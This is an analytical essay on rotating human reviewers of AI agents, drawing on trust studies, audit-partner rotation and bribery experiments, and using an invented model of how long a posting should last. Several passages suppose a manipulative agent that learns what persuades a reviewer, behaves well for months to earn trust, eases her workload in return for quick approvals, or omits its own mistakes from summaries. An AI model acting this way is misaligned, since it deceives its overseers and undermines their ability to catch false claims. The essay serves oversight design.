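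*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that more programming students reported a loss of trust in an AI assistant after extended use than just after starting. Just after starting, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After extended use, 39% reported a rise and 37% a fall. This may be because programmers often find out quickly when code doesn't work.

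As users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gain experience, they seem to stop approving every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's own account, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The figures don't show whether this catches more faults than approving every step, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

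In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with one AI model. Before each conversation, they filled in questionnaires on their trust in language models and their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The paper publishes the data without reporting whether trust rose, so researchers could use the data to check whether it did, and whether it rose less among people with a high need for cognition.

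### Tired reviewers and well-informed agents

Attention fades within a single shift, too soon for a change of posting to help. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps after about half an hour. A reviewer who gets worse during a shift needs breaks and a change of task that day.

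Constant requests for approval can also wear people down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability, because users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving without looking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this can happen unnoticed long before any failure gets through. A newcomer given the same queue will probably tire of it too, so cutting the number of requests should help more than replacing the person who answers them.

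In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who supervise AI agents said their attention often wandered while the agent worked, but that seeing it fail could make them careful again. Seeded test cases might have the same effect without staff having to rotate.

Rotation would also separate an AI from a reviewer just as it had learned what persuades her. An agent that has argued with one reviewer for a year could have learned which risks she worries about and which kinds of evidence she never opens. So far, though, giving an AI a memory of the user has had little effect in studies. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, it made almost no difference to people's attachment. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people whose model had a memory of earlier conversations accepted no more of its impossible suggestions than people whose model had no memory. They did accept more of the plausible ones, but that result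 came from an exploratory analysis.

Neither AI was trying to mislead anyone, so a manipulative agent might make much better use of the information it had. Even then, moving the reviewer is an expensive remedy, and her employer could instead regularly delete the agent's memory of her. Moving her may also do little good if the agent can still read the whole team's approval history, because it may already have a good deal of information about her replacement.

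### What a newcomer doesn't know

Jones and colleagues found that people's reliance on an AI started high and fell only when they learned that it had been wrong. The usual argument for rotation assumes something closer to the opposite, that people start out wary and gradually relax.

In their first experiment, where students got feedback, an AI that was always wrong won 56% of its disagreements in the first conversation but only 35% in the fourth. If a new student had then taken over without knowing about those conversations, the AI would presumably have won more than half again. Similarly, when a reviewer who has caught an agent in several false claims leaves, her replacement won't know to be suspicious of it unless somebody has written that down.

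Rotation can also remove undeserved trust. When the AI in the same experiment was always right, its success rate at persuasion rose from 80% to 95% over the four conversations. A manipulative AI could behave well for months to earn that trust, but would have to start again with a new reviewer. Even then, its success rate would only drop back to 80%, which is still very high.

When students never learned the answers, the AI's success showed no clear trend over the five conversations, so rotation would have had little trust or distrust to reset. Five conversations in one sitting can't show what happens over a year, but they suggest that rotation matters most where reviewers get feedback, and that its effect there depends on whether the feedback has been good or bad.

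An employer also loses expertise when it rotates staff. In the medical experiments, experienced professionals usually resisted wrong advice better than beginners. A replacement reviewer would rarely be a complete beginner, but she might need months to learn how an unfamiliar system normally behaves.

### Auditors who have to move on

Regulators have long worried that auditors get too friendly with the companies whose accounts they check on behalf of investors. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews the lead partner's work must each step down after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. These limits followed the collapse of the energy company Enron; before that, a lead partner could stay for seven years and return after two. EU Regulation 537/2014 lets partners stay for up to seven years at listed companies, banks and insurers. It also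 requires those companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) found in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* that the American rule had little visible effect on audit quality. Using confidential data from the American audit regulator, they followed 3,333 clients of six large firms through 3,852 changes of partner from 2008 to 2014. Their measures of quality included signs of manipulated earnings, corrections to published accounts and faults found by inspectors. On average, audits got no worse as a partner approached the five-year limit, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them.

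Companies did announce corrections to their accounts more often in the two years after a new partner arrived. The new partners may have been finding errors that their predecessors had missed, but the other measures give little support to that explanation.

Audit firms worked hard to prevent disruption when partners changed. Total hours on an audit rose in a new partner's first year and then fell steadily. At large and complex clients, the incoming partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one before the handover. Switching audit firms replaces everyone at once, and inspectors were more likely to find fault with the audit in the first year after a switch, probably because the new firm didn't know the client yet. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, also found more disruption when several members of a team started together. An employer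 that rotates AI overseers should therefore stagger the changes.

The study can't show what would happen without rotation, because every partner in it faced the five-year limit. That limit may be short enough to prevent a decline that would otherwise appear in year eight. American auditors also face inspections and lawsuits, which may keep them careful whoever the client is. Earlier studies, many of them smaller or from other countries, have conflicting results on whether mandatory partner rotation improves audits, worsens them or has no effect.

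The biggest difference from AI oversight is that an auditor's client pays the fees and can take its business elsewhere, so a partner has a financial reason to keep it happy. An AI agent can't pay its reviewer. If rotation does little even for auditors, who have this incentive, there is less reason to expect it to help much with AI overseers. But few AI overseers are inspected the way auditors are, so there might be more problems for rotation to correct.

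### Officials who can be bribed

Rotation worked much better in a bribery experiment that Abbink reported in *Staff Rotation* (1999), published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. The German government had just introduced rotation for officials in sensitive posts, and nobody knew whether it reduced corruption.

In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could send up to nine units of play money to a player acting as an official, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. An official who accepted received three times the amount sent, at a 0.3% risk that both players would be thrown out and lose their earnings. The official then chose between two options. One gave both players 36 units. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took three from each of the 16 other people in the room.

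| | Same pair throughout | New pair every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Decisions that favoured the firm at others' expense | 43% | 14% |

With a new partner each time, firms offered less and officials returned fewer favours, even when the officials had taken a bribe. Abbink's figures for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same game, so participants weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. But later experiments also found less corruption among officials under rotation. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes but reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when their partners were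 strangers.

Rotation seems to have worked by making it pointless to invest in a relationship. In fixed pairs, firms offered 3.4 units more after a favourable decision than after an honest one, but with rotation the difference was only 1.2. A misled reviewer isn't returning a favour, and she usually doesn't know she has done anything wrong, so there may be no such bargain for rotation to break. An AI might come closest to bribery by making her working day easier whenever she approved things quickly.

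The experiment also left out the drawbacks of rotation. Abbink points out that real officials need retraining and know less about their cases after each move.

### How long should a posting last?

A simple model shows how these costs and benefits trade off. Suppose that a reviewer who has been in her post for t months accepts this percentage of an AI's false claims:

10 + 20e^(−t/3) + t

The 10 stands for false claims that would fool anyone. The second term is inexperience, which adds 20 points on her first day and shrinks by almost two-thirds every three months. The last term is growing trust, which adds one point a month. All the numbers in the formula are invented.

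She accepts 30% of false claims on her first day, 19% after six months and 34% after two years. If each reviewer stays for T months and an equally inexperienced one then takes over, the average over a posting is:

10 + 60(1 − e^(−T/3))/T + T/2

| Length of posting | Average share of false claims accepted |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 24.1% |
| 6 months | 21.6% |
| 10 months | 20.8% |
| 16 months | 21.7% |
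| 24 months | 24.5% |

The best posting lasts about ten months, although the reviewer is sharpest after about six. Keeping her past her peak makes sense because her replacement would start with an error rate of 30%. The best time to move her is when her current error rate has risen back to the average for the whole posting, about 21%.

Any posting between 6 and 16 months comes within one percentage point of the best result, so an employer could choose whichever length fits its training schedule. Very short postings do badly because the team always consists of beginners.

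The result depends much more on how fast trust grows:

| Growth in false claims accepted, per month | Best posting | Average share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never rotate | Falls towards 10% |
| 0.25 points | 22 months | 15.5% |
| 0.5 points | 15 months | 17.7% |
| 1 point | 10 months | 20.8% |
| 2 points | 6 months | 24.6% |

If reviewers' trust in the AI doesn't grow over time, rotation is never worthwhile, because it only replaces experienced reviewers with beginners. The same is true if reviewers trust the AI too much from the first day and stay that way, as people without feedback did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The studies of long-term trust recorded feelings and habits but not how many false claims people accepted each month, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly reviewers become more likely to accept them.

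An employer could measure how quickly reviewers get worse by seeding their work with false claims. If they get worse by one percentage point a month, reviewers in this model accept 20% of false claims after nine months and 31% after 21, by which time inexperience no longer matters. Showing that such a rise wasn't due to chance would take roughly 250 seeded false claims at each stage, or 25 for each of ten reviewers. If their results didn't get worse over the year, the employer would have no reason to rotate them.

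Warning signs in ordinary records are easier to collect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. A reviewer who is improving also speeds up, so these signs are better for deciding whose work to check than whom to rotate.

### Fresh eyes without a new job

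A second reviewer who hasn't talked with the AI can offer a fresh look without the first being rotated out. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a hint from the AI that gave no reasons persuaded far fewer people than a conversation did. The second reviewer should therefore ideally see the code and the original request but not the agent's explanation.

In the model, cutting postings from 24 months to 10 lowers the average share of false claims accepted from 24.5% to 20.8%. A second reviewer would achieve the same reduction by stopping 15% of the false claims that got past the first. That seems a modest target, unless the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Checking everything twice would be expensive, but an employer could reserve a second review for changes that are hard to undo.

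Employers could also rotate cases instead of staff. If software assigned each change at random to one of several qualified reviewers, an agent couldn't prepare its argument for a particular person. Abbink's experiment supports this more directly than it supports moving staff, because the officials kept their role throughout and only their partners changed. But if every agent in the company runs on the same model, reviewers will still be familiar with it and may trust the next agent as much as the last.

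Another kind of rotation keeps people in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes moving staff between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, to prevent fatigue and a habit of deferring to the system. An engineer who spends one week in six writing and reviewing code without an agent would keep up the skills she needs to notice an agent's mistakes.

When someone has to leave, a good handover can preserve much of what she learned. If it halved the newcomer's initial handicap in the model, from 20 points to 10, the best average would fall from 20.8% to 17.3%. The best posting length would fall to about six months, because each change of staff would do less harm. Audit firms' use of shadowing suggests that they consider this preparation worth paying for.

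The most valuable part of a handover between AI overseers is probably a list of the agent's claims that proved false, with a note on how each was discovered. The list should also include unwelcome claims that proved true, so that the newcomer doesn't just learn to reject everything. Nobody has tested whether reading about another person's experience lowers trust as much as being fooled oneself, but a few sentences of warning had a large effect on persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. The outgoing reviewer should write the list from her own records, because the agent could leave its own mistakes out of a summary.
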